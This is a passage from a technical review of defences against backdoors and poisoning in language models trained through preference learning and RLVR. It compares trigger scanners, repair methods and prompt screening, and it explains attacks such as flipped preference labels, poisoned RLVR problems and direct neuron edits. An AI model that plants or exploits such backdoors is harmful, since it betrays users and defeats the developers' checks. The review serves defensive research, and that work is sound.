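Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. If $r(i)$ is the pair's rank, with 1 for the highest score, its weight is

$$w_i = e^{-(K+1-r(i))/\tau} \quad\text{for } r(i)\le K$$

All other pairs have a weight of 1. A small $\tau$ makes the method behave like Trim-K, and a large one makes it behave like ordinary DPO.

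Trimming limits the damage from surviving flips but introduces an error of its own, because the removed pairs may have been correct and informative. With $N$ pairs in total and $\delta$ as the highest remaining score, the gradient differs from the one on the full clean dataset by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{cost of removing pairs}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}$$

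where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. For 10,000 pairs, take $K$ as 100, the average removed score as 1.5 and $\delta$ as 1.2. The cost of removal is then at most 0.027 and the surviving flips contribute at most 0.012, or 0.039 in total. Without any defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by at most 100 × 1.5/10,000, which is 0.015.

So the guaranteed limit is always worse with the defence than without it, because the first term alone exceeds the worst case for ordinary DPO. The actual effect of removing pairs may be well below its limit, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that the theorem ranks the methods. Evidence for trimming therefore has to come from experiments.

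They ran their main experiments on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one that ordinary DPO learned from clean data, so lower is better. When the flipped labels belonged to the highest-scoring pairs, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155, Soft-Trim-K by 0.064 and Trim-K by 0.018. This is the most favourable case for trimming, because Trim-K discards the kind of pair that the attacker flips.

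A second attack chose flips that would move the model towards a particular target. The best results against this attack came from adding a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. The divergence was 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with both the penalty and Trim-K. At lower flip rates, the loss of good data and the bias from the penalty could outweigh the benefit.

None of these attacks used a trigger, and the main experiments used log-linear policies on features from a small text encoder, not a full language model. In the earlier example, each of the 100 triggered pairs would contain a refusal and a harmful answer, but 5,000 clean pairs might too. If the poisoned pairs scored about the same as those clean pairs, removing the 100 highest-scoring pairs would catch about two poisoned ones. Catching most of the poisoned pairs would mean discarding thousands of clean pairs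 that teach the model to refuse.

### Comparing groups of annotators

An attacker who controls one annotator's account can change only that annotator's choices. Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025) use this kind of limit in COBRA, which bases the reward on consensus instead of trusting all feedback equally.

Consensus among reward models could help against a trigger. Suppose a developer divides the annotators into ten groups, one of which contains the attacker, and trains a reward model on each group's data. On a triggered prompt, nine reward models score the refusal 2 points higher than the harmful answer, and the tenth scores the harmful answer 30 points higher. The average gap favours the harmful answer by 1.2 points, but the median gap still favours the refusal by 2. The other nine groups don't need to have seen the trigger, because a phrase usually has little effect on a reward model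 that has learned nothing about it.

This works only if the pairs are grouped by the person or supplier they came from. If the developer divides them at random, 100 flipped pairs put about ten in every group, and each reward model may learn the trigger. An attacker with accounts in six groups could also control the median. Consensus therefore suits paid annotators with verified identities better than anonymous upvotes, where one person can open many accounts. Ghitu and Wicker's voting system for DPO also depends on how widely the poison spreads. In both methods, each model has less data to learn from.

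### Looking inside the reward model

SAFER uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is meant to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or discriminatory language. Shi and colleagues used 16,384 features and allowed 64 to be active at a time.

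They look for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. If $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ over the preferred answers and $h_i^-$ its total over the rejected ones, the feature's score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features and stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rates how relevant the top features are to safety, from 1 to 5. In a sample of 500 features, it gave the same rating as human judges more than 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with a rating of 5 and divided them into safe and unsafe ones.

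Each answer's score is the activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, divided by the answer's length in tokens. A pair's score is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Suppose a refusal scores 0.1 and a harmful answer scores −0.1. The pair scores 0.2 if the annotator preferred the refusal and −0.2 if someone flipped the label. Flipped safety pairs should therefore rank lowest, and the developer can remove the lowest-scoring pairs and retrain.

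Shi and colleagues tested this on the original datasets, whose errors occurred naturally. Removing the lowest 4% raised the billion-parameter reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and a three-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more than 4% didn't help further, probably because the method began to discard unusual but useful pairs.

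These gains are modest and don't show that SAFER removes a backdoor. It is still one of the more promising methods for this stage because it scores the comparison itself and doesn't need to know the trigger. In the example with 10,000 pairs, removing 4% would remove 400, which could include all 100 flips. It is unclear whether the scores remain reliable when the reward model has learned from the poisoned pairs, since the trigger might change the activity that SAFER measures. The 32 features concern safety, so SAFER would probably miss a backdoor that promotes a product or lengthens answers.

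### Six existing defences against an RLHF backdoor

Dutta and colleagues tested six defences that other researchers had developed for other settings. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and DPO, and poisoned 10% of the data with 2,000 different angry sentences. GPT-4.1 classified the answers as harmful or not, and its labels matched those of human judges on 98.5% of a sample of 200.

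| Defence | ASR, trigger sentences from training | ASR, new trigger sentences | Harmful answers to normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| ONION | 69.7% | 70.5% | 21.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 74.1% | 72.5% | 22.7% |
| Activation clustering | 76.4% | 75.2% | 26.3% |
| BEEAR (repairs the finished model) | 74.9% | 72.7% | 24.6% |
| WAG (averages the weights with another model's) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 18.2% |
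| CleanGen (replaces suspect tokens during generation) | 73.3% | 72.3% | 21.7% |

Only WAG substantially weakened the backdoor, which still worked more than half the time. The two clustering methods did badly even though a 10% poison rate should have helped them. With 2,000 different sentences, the poisoned examples may not have formed one compact group. Activation clustering also left the model more harmful on normal prompts, perhaps because it discarded useful safety examples.

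CleanGen's result is the most surprising, because it had done better than any other defence against jailbreaking in the BackdoorLLM benchmark. The tests used different models, triggers and poison rates as well as different training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO. The DPO experiment also poisoned the SFT data, so it doesn't measure the effect of poisoning preference data alone. It does show that CleanGen's good results after SFT don't guarantee that it will work well after DPO.

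Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It did poorly with only general knowledge of backdoors. It caught more of them, with fewer false alarms, when the researchers told it that the triggers were emotional, and did better still when they described the sentences' style. A language model may therefore be useful for checking a particular suspicion, but few defenders would know this much about the trigger.

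At a 2024 conference on secure machine learning, Rando, Tramèr and others ran a public competition to test whether people could find backdoor triggers without access to the poisoned pairs. Participants searched several RLHF-trained language models, knowing that each had a backdoor and that a single string would activate it on any prompt. A buyer checking an unfamiliar model would know neither of these things, and if the model responded to thousands of angry sentences, there would be no single string to find.

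### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

RLVR has no preference labels for an attacker to flip, but Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning its training problems. Their 200 poisoned problems worked about equally well on training sets of different sizes, much like the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Guo and colleagues compared four defences on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had backdoored through either SFT or RLVR. Two of them, RPO and Self-Reminder, are general jailbreak defences that add protective text to the prompt. The other two, CleanGen and CROW, are designed to counter backdoors, and CROW does so by retraining the finished model.

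| Model | No defence | RPO | Self-Reminder | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 13.9% | 13.2% | 12.8% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| SFT backdoor, 50 examples | 67.4% | 62.0% | 53.5% | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| SFT backdoor, 200 examples | 78.8% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| RLVR backdoor, 200 problems | 68.9% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the SFT backdoor with 50 examples and the RLVR backdoor, because they were about equally strong without a defence. RPO and Self-Reminder had similar effects on both. CleanGen and CROW reduced the SFT backdoor almost to the level of a clean model but left most of the RLVR backdoor intact.

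Guo and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a shallow link between a trigger and particular responses, while reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do. They didn't test this directly, but it fits another result. On types of harmful task not covered in training, the RLVR backdoor had an ASR of 81.9%, compared with 38.9% for the SFT backdoor with 200 examples. CleanGen may also struggle because RLVR strengthens harmful answers that the clean model could already produce, so the token probabilities of the backdoored and clean models may differ less.

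Ordinary safety tests would also be less likely to expose the RLVR backdoor than one planted through SFT. The model's safety score on prompts without the trigger fell from 33.6 to 32.1, whereas 200 poisoned SFT examples reduced it to 25.5. Longer reasoning didn't protect the small reasoning model tested. The ASR was 83% when the model reasoned for fewer than 500 tokens and 87% when it used more than 1,500. However, the trigger in this attack is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues accept makes it easier to detect than a short phrase.

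These results seem to conflict with a claim by Sanderson and colleagues that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is robust to preference poisoning under their assumptions. GRPO is the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used for their attack. For each problem, the model writes several answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others':

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

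Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers pass the check and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for the two that pass and about −0.6 for the others.

Flipping preferences can't corrupt a reward that comes from a fixed rule, because the rule doesn't learn from preferences. But the rule scores only the final answer. Guo and colleagues wrote poisoned problems so that the model tended to reach a correct final answer only when it also complied with a harmful request. The rule therefore rewarded harmful responses even though it scored the answers correctly. The two findings are compatible because one concerns poisoned preferences and the other concerns poisoned problems.

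The fixed rule, not GRPO, protects against flipped preferences. Using GRPO with a reward model trained on people's preferences brings that risk back.

The formula also suggests a countermeasure, which Guo and colleagues did not test. The developer could give a reward only if the final answer is correct and a separate safety check accepts the whole response. On a poisoned problem, harmful responses would then receive a reward of 0, as refusals do. If all eight rewards are equal, none is above the average, so GRPO would not reinforce any of the responses. The defence would work only as well as the safety check, which would have to read the full response, including any reasoning before the final answer.

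## Scanning and repairing a finished model

Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can scan the model for a backdoor, try to repair it, or reject it and use another. Rejecting it takes the least work if a similar model is available from a more trustworthy source. Repair makes more sense when the model is hard to replace. Some repair methods can be used without first confirming that the model has a backdoor.

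### Searching for the trigger

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, compares two ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

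Trigger inversion is harder in large language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token triggers, and a search can't move gradually between words as it can between shades of a pixel. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that the search has to exclude words that legitimately produce the suspected response. For example, "magnificent" makes a classifier call a review positive, but it isn't a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because a trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

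Two newer scanners avoid searching through every possible trigger. One gets candidate triggers from text the model has memorised, and the other looks for the attacker's target response instead of the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced the scanner in February of that year. It relies on the model having memorised some of the examples that taught it the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it extracts memorised examples, finds strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers. In more detail:

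1. The scanner prompts the model with only the special markers from its chat template and lets it continue. A backdoored model tends to produce fragments of its poisoning data, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It compares many of these outputs and isolates the strings that recur.
3. It runs the model with each candidate and examines the attention pattern, which shows how strongly the model connects each token with the others. A trigger tends to hold the model's attention in isolation from the rest of the prompt.
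4. It also checks whether the output becomes much less random. If ten first words were equally likely, their entropy would be 3.3 bits. If a trigger raised one of them to 99%, the entropy would fall to about 0.1 bits.

The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, and without retraining the model. But AI News notes that it needs the weights and the tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens), so a customer of a hosted service can't use it.

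The scanner did well against fixed triggers. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code produce more varied output, and the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with such backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book's title, would not have activated it. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would have found none related to the backdoor, though the test covered only one model.

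Backdoors also respond to inexact triggers. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted a jailbreaking backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a random string as the trigger. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests without a trigger, 84% with the string, and 33% with a different nonsense word that was not in its training data. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative words can activate a backdoor. This makes scanning easier, because an approximate trigger may be enough to reveal the backdoor, but it also means that blocking the recovered phrase doesn't make the model safe.

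### BAIT

BAIT, a 2025 scanner, looks for the attacker's response. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), its main assumption is that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the attacker's response will complete that response even without the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one. After each, it looks for a next token that is likely across many unrelated prompts. For prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the tokens $v$ chosen so far, the average probability of a next token $w$ is

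$$\bar{P}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(w \mid x_i, v)$$

Suppose the backdoor makes the model begin its answers with "You are stupid". After "You", a clean model might continue with "can" for one question and "should" for another, so few words have a high average probability across questions. The backdoored model gives "are" and then "stupid" a high probability whatever the question. BAIT treats such a sequence as the attacker's target and flags the model. The number of first words BAIT has to try depends only on the size of the vocabulary, not on the length of the trigger.

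BAIT had a reported average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models covering eight designs and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, 2026). ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

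BAIT depends on the backdoored model giving much the same response each time. A jailbreaking backdoor produces a different harmful answer to every request, and *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed such a backdoor planted through reinforcement learning. Harmless stock phrases could also cause false alarms, because many models continue "I'm sorry" in the same way across a wide range of prompts. Someone therefore has to judge whether a flagged sequence is malicious.

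### Acting on a scan result

ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds and doesn't give the false-positive rate at the threshold a buyer would use. Whether a scanner is useful can depend on that rate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 downloadable models have a backdoor and a scanner catches 90% of them. If it also flags 5% of the clean models, it will raise about 498 false alarms alongside 45 correct ones, so only 8% of the flagged models will be backdoored. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about ten and raise that share to 82%. A buyer should ask for the false-positive rate on models similar to their own, including clean models that other people have fine-tuned.

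Some alarms may be caused by real faults that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, mistaken shortcuts a model learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too, so the buyer is at risk even if the supplier is honest.

A recovered trigger is better evidence than a suspicious score, because the buyer can test it by inserting it into prompts. It can also help with repair. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Its method finds the trigger in a prompt, then uses it to guide further training on 512 clean prompts, with a frozen copy of the model supplying the correct predictions. This reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 1%. The method for finding the trigger doesn't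 carry over directly to ordinary language models, but the result suggests that repair may be much easier once the trigger is known.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair models. AI News says the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

### Correcting the model's internal activity

BEEAR and CROW repair a model without looking for the trigger. BEEAR assumes that different triggers shift the model's internal activity in a similar direction. The defender first searches for a shift $\delta$ that produces bad behaviour when added to the activations $h$ at a middle layer:

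$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x,\, h + \delta)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{\text{bad}}$ is the start of an unwanted answer. The defender then trains the weights to give a safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$ despite the shift:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\log P_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x,\, h + \delta^*)$$

The two steps alternate, so the defender keeps searching for shifts that still work. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, the unwanted answer began with "Sure". This suits jailbreaking, but the answer from a backdoor that recommends a product may not begin that way, so the defender has to guess what the attacker wanted.

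CROW makes a different assumption, that a trigger causes unusually abrupt changes between one layer and the next. It fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean prompts and penalises differences between neighbouring layers. If $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and there are $N$ layers, the penalty has the form

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N-1}\big(1-\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})\big)$$

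The cosine is 1 when the two layers' activity points in the same direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. CROW also alters the input slightly during training so that the layers stay consistent when their activity is disturbed. It does not require the defender to guess the attacker's aim or have a clean copy of the model.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues' own method starts by planting another backdoor. They first measured what triggers do inside the model. For a trigger $t$, they averaged the change it causes at layer $\ell$ over a set of prompts:

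$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

Two jailbreaking backdoors with the same type of trigger caused very similar changes in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. With different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Similar outputs could explain part of this, so the researchers compared the backdoors with a jailbreak that needs no backdoor, using 16 prompts on which all three methods produced similar answers. The two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak.

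If different backdoors share part of their mechanism, removing one may disable another. A defender can use this by fine-tuning the suspect model to answer harmful requests when a known "dummy" trigger is present, then fine-tuning it to refuse them. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 examples for each step. The table gives their results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Quality" is a score out of 10 for the helpfulness of ordinary answers.

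| Defence | Inserted string: ASR | Style: ASR | Sentence structure: ASR | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

Fine-tuning on refusals alone was much less effective, so planting and removing the dummy seems to matter. BEEAR's success against the inserted string is misleading, because the repaired model's quality score fell to 1.6 and it was hardly usable. The dummy method also worked on larger models and against several backdoors at once, although on Mistral-7B the quality score fell from about 4.6 to 4.0.

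The defender has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the attacker's was a jailbreak, removing the dummy barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR). A defender could plant several dummies, but this would take more work and might damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a backdoor to differ from likely dummies. Each ASR comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so one prompt changes it by about one percentage point.

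BackFlush tries to avoid guessing the attacker's aim. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, teach the suspect model some harmless new material, in this case science questions, and then make it unlearn that material. They report that existing backdoors disappear along with it. To unlearn the material, they push its internal representation $h$ towards the opposite of its starting direction $h_0$ by minimising

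$$1 - \cos(h, -h_0)$$

This is 2 at the start, when $h$ equals $h_0$, and 0 once the direction has reversed. Meanwhile, training continues on benign data to preserve the model's other abilities.

On three models, BackFlush reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from between 93% and 99% to 1% or less. In the same tests, BEEAR left it at about 30% to 33%, and *Backdoor Collapse*, which also plants known triggers and removes them, left it at 13% to 27%. The BackFlush paper describes experiments on Llama and Qwen models with one billion parameters but labels its results as coming from versions with eight and seven billion, so these figures need independent confirmation.

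BackFlush also includes a detection test based on the idea that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The defender gives the suspect model and a clean model some new triggered examples and flags the suspect if its initial loss is lower by more than a threshold. This step requires a clean model, although Rachapudi and colleagues present BackFlush as not relying on one. They also planted the original backdoors using one half of a dataset and tested detection on the other half, so the suspect model may have had a lower loss because it had already been trained on similar examples. They report the gap in loss but not how often a harmless fine-tuned model would also be flagged.

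### Merging and editing weights

Merging dilutes a backdoor by averaging the suspect model's weights with those of other models. If $k$ models started from the same base weights $\theta_0$ and training changed model $i$ by $\Delta_i$, their average is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i$$

If four models' weights are averaged and only one model has the backdoor, the backdoor's contribution shrinks to a quarter, while changes that all four share keep their full strength. The defender needs other models with the same architecture but without the same backdoor. Models from the same careless supplier are a poor choice because they may share one.

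In Rachapudi and colleagues' tests, backdoor attacks still succeeded 20% to 27% of the time after merging. Clean accuracy stayed above 92%, but perplexity on simple stories rose from under 6 to between 13 and 15, a serious loss of quality. With BackFlush, perplexity stayed between 6 and 7.

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective edit called ProtoPurify. To create example backdoors, the defender trains two copies of the same base model, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, then subtracts the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's. The result is roughly the change that the backdoor caused. Averaging many such differences gives a "prototype", and the defender picks the prototype that most resembles the difference between the suspect model's weights and its base model's.

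ProtoPurify then splits the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix into simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}$$

Each component $a_i b_i^{\top}$ has a strength $\lambda_i$. If a component matches the prototype unusually well, the defender multiplies its strength by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ removes the component. Lower layers mostly handle basic language, so the method edits only the layers above the point where resemblance to the prototype rises sharply.

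Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using classification tasks and conversation. They report an ASR below 10%, and as low as 1.6% in some cases, with clean performance falling by less than 3%. The defender runs the demanding simulations only once for each base model, which suits a company that checks many models. However, the defender must have the original base weights, and a new kind of backdoor might not resemble any prototype. Chen and colleagues excluded prototypes made from the dataset they were testing on, but the remaining prototypes may include some made with the same type of attack.

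### Dirty and clean labels

Several of these repairs rely on backdoors resembling one another internally. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested how far this holds when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. They compared BEEAR and CROW with two newer methods, RepGuard and DeCE, which regularise or reshape a model's internal representations. The tests covered news topics, film reviews and a safety dataset, each with three types of trigger. These are the average ASRs:

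| Defence | Dirty-label poisoning | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

A defender who doesn't know how the attacker labelled the poison can't rely on any one of these methods. Combining BEEAR or CROW with RepGuard might help, but Zeng and colleagues did not test combinations, and one repair could interfere with another.

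The overall pattern is more certain than the exact figures. Zeng and colleagues say the results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the undefended ASRs for news and film reviews match those they report elsewhere for Gemma-2-9B. CROW's ASR of 15.6% also conflicts with other results. Iwahana and colleagues found that CROW left an ASR of at least 76% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and BackdoorLLM reports that it had no effect on jailbreaking. Zeng and colleagues used what they call classification-style settings, which may explain part of the difference, so it is safer to rely on the worse results for a model that writes free text.

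To explain the split, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. They measured the margin $g$, the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. The margin's total change has three parts:

$$\underbrace{g_{\text{clean},\text{trigger}} - g_{\text{clean},\text{none}}}_{\text{trigger alone}} + \underbrace{g_{\text{poisoned},\text{none}} - g_{\text{clean},\text{none}}}_{\text{poisoned weights alone}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{both together}}$$

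The interaction $I$ is what remains after subtracting the first two parts. For a dirty-label backdoor triggered by a phrase, the margin rose by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, so the interaction was 18.2.

Zeng and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activity into features. Among the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor, 27 to 35 were "interaction" features in the dirty-label models, compared with 10 to 16 in the clean-label ones. These features are nearly inactive unless a poisoned model receives the trigger. One had an activity of 14.1 in that case and no more than 0.5 in the other three combinations of poisoned or clean model, with or without the trigger. In the clean-label models, the largest group was "mixed" features (23 to 26 of the 60), which are also active during normal operation.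 A typical one had an activity of 26 to 29 normally and 53 when the backdoor was active.

This suggests that BEEAR and CROW can suppress a separate backdoor mechanism but struggle when the backdoor strengthens something the model already uses. RepGuard and DeCE would instead struggle with a separate mechanism. This explanation fits the results, but Zeng and colleagues did not check which features each defence changed.

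They did test whether the features matter, by "clamping" suspicious ones to their values in a reference model. In the example above, clamping would return the mixed feature to its normal level without switching it off. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the ASR was at most 15.4% in every setting, with clean or dirty labels. With only the public base model, it was below 10% in most settings but reached 28.2% in the worst case. Clean accuracy changed little.

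These are probably best-case figures, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they achieved with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR to choose the best setting. Clamping also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model and has to operate whenever the model runs. Zeng and colleagues describe it mainly as a test of their explanation.

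A feature that detects a backdoor well may be useless for repairing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch languages and found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Switching off those in the attention and MLP components, the main parts of each layer, rarely stopped the behaviour. Features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, could stop it.

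### Poison from preference training

In principle, these repairs could also remove a backdoor that entered through RLHF, but the experiments provide little support for this.

| Method | Tested on poison that entered through RLHF or DPO? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | No result reported |
| BAIT | No result reported, but it missed a backdoor from another form of reinforcement learning |
| BEEAR | With DPO after poisoned SFT, where it had little effect |
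| CROW | No result reported, but it left most of an RLVR backdoor intact |
| Merging | With DPO after poisoned SFT, where the backdoor still worked more than half the time |
| Dummy backdoor | No, only SFT |
| BackFlush | No, although its threat model includes RLHF |
| ProtoPurify | No, only fine-tuning and weight editing |
| RepGuard, DeCE and feature clamping | Not in Zeng and colleagues' tests |

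Some of these methods may work less well after RLHF. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised poisoning examples, but reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates, so there may be less text to recover. ProtoPurify's prototypes come from simulated attacks, and the defender would probably have to simulate poisoned preference training as well, which is possible but takes more resources than fine-tuning.

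### Comparing the model with its original

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly doesn't need to poison any training data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes Lazarus, a technique that planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, but anyone who gained access to a company's storage or development systems could alter the company's models this way.

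Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look for them, but say that reliable detection requires the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a model, while this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places.

A rough example shows why the original helps so much. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of 400,000 neurons a distance of 0.01, and an attacker moves ten of them a distance of 5. The squared distances add up to 40 for the fine-tuning and 250 for the attack, so the ten neurons account for 86% of the total. Without the original, the defender sees only the final weights, and a neuron that has moved by 5 may not stand out.

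Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends limiting what an agent may do and comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. If the file should be identical to the original, comparing cryptographic fingerprints is enough. If someone has fine-tuned the model, the defender has to examine where the weights changed. Quantization complicates this because it slightly alters almost every weight, so the defender should quantize the original in the same way before comparing the two.

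The comparison works best against small, concentrated edits. A backdoor from poisoned SFT or preference data may change the weights as broadly as legitimate training does, and the Lazarus work doesn't test this case. If the poison was already in the pretraining data, the original model has the same backdoor, so the comparison won't reveal it.

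## Detecting triggers and suppressing backdoors during generation

Customers who rent access to a model can't scan or repair its weights, and even a repaired model may still respond to its trigger. In both cases, a defender can still intervene while the model is in use. They can screen each prompt before the model answers, change how the model chooses its output tokens, or give it examples or training that help it resist a planted instruction. ONION and RAP screen inputs for classifiers, but screening inputs for models that generate free text requires a different signal.

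### Screening prompts with a harmful probe

A jailbreaking backdoor produces a different harmful answer to every request, but the refusals that these answers replace are much alike. BEAT, a method that Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probe before You Talk*, therefore looks for missing refusals. It works as follows:

1. The defender collects some harmful requests, samples several answers to each, and keeps the request whose answers are most alike. This is the probe, which the model should refuse almost every time.
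2. The defender samples ten answers to the probe, stopping each after ten tokens, and stores them.
3. When a user's prompt arrives, BEAT attaches it to the probe and samples ten more openings.
4. A small language model turns each opening into a vector that represents its meaning, and BEAT measures how far the two sets of vectors are apart.
5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, BEAT treats the prompt as triggered.

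An ordinary prompt hardly affects the model's refusal of the probe. A trigger switches off the safety training for the whole text, so the model starts complying with the probe as well. The probe must be harmful because the trigger has little effect on answers to harmless questions.

If $a_i$ are the vectors for the probe alone and $b_j$ those for the probe with the user's prompt, the distance is

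$$D = \min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big)$$

$K$ is the number of samples in each set. Each answer has weight $1/K$, and $f_{ij}$ is how much of answer $i$'s weight the method matches with answer $j$. $D$ is the smallest average change needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that all refusals have the same vector and that compliant answers lie 0.8 away from it. $D$ is then 0.64 if a triggered prompt makes eight of the ten answers compliant, and 0.08 if a clean prompt changes one answer.

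Yi and colleagues planted SFT backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 50 poisoned examples in a training set of 150. On two sets of harmful requests, BEAT's average ROC-AUC was above 0.99, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 for ONION. BEAT caught every triggered prompt at a false-positive rate of 5%. On Llama, its ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99 with only ten poisoned examples.

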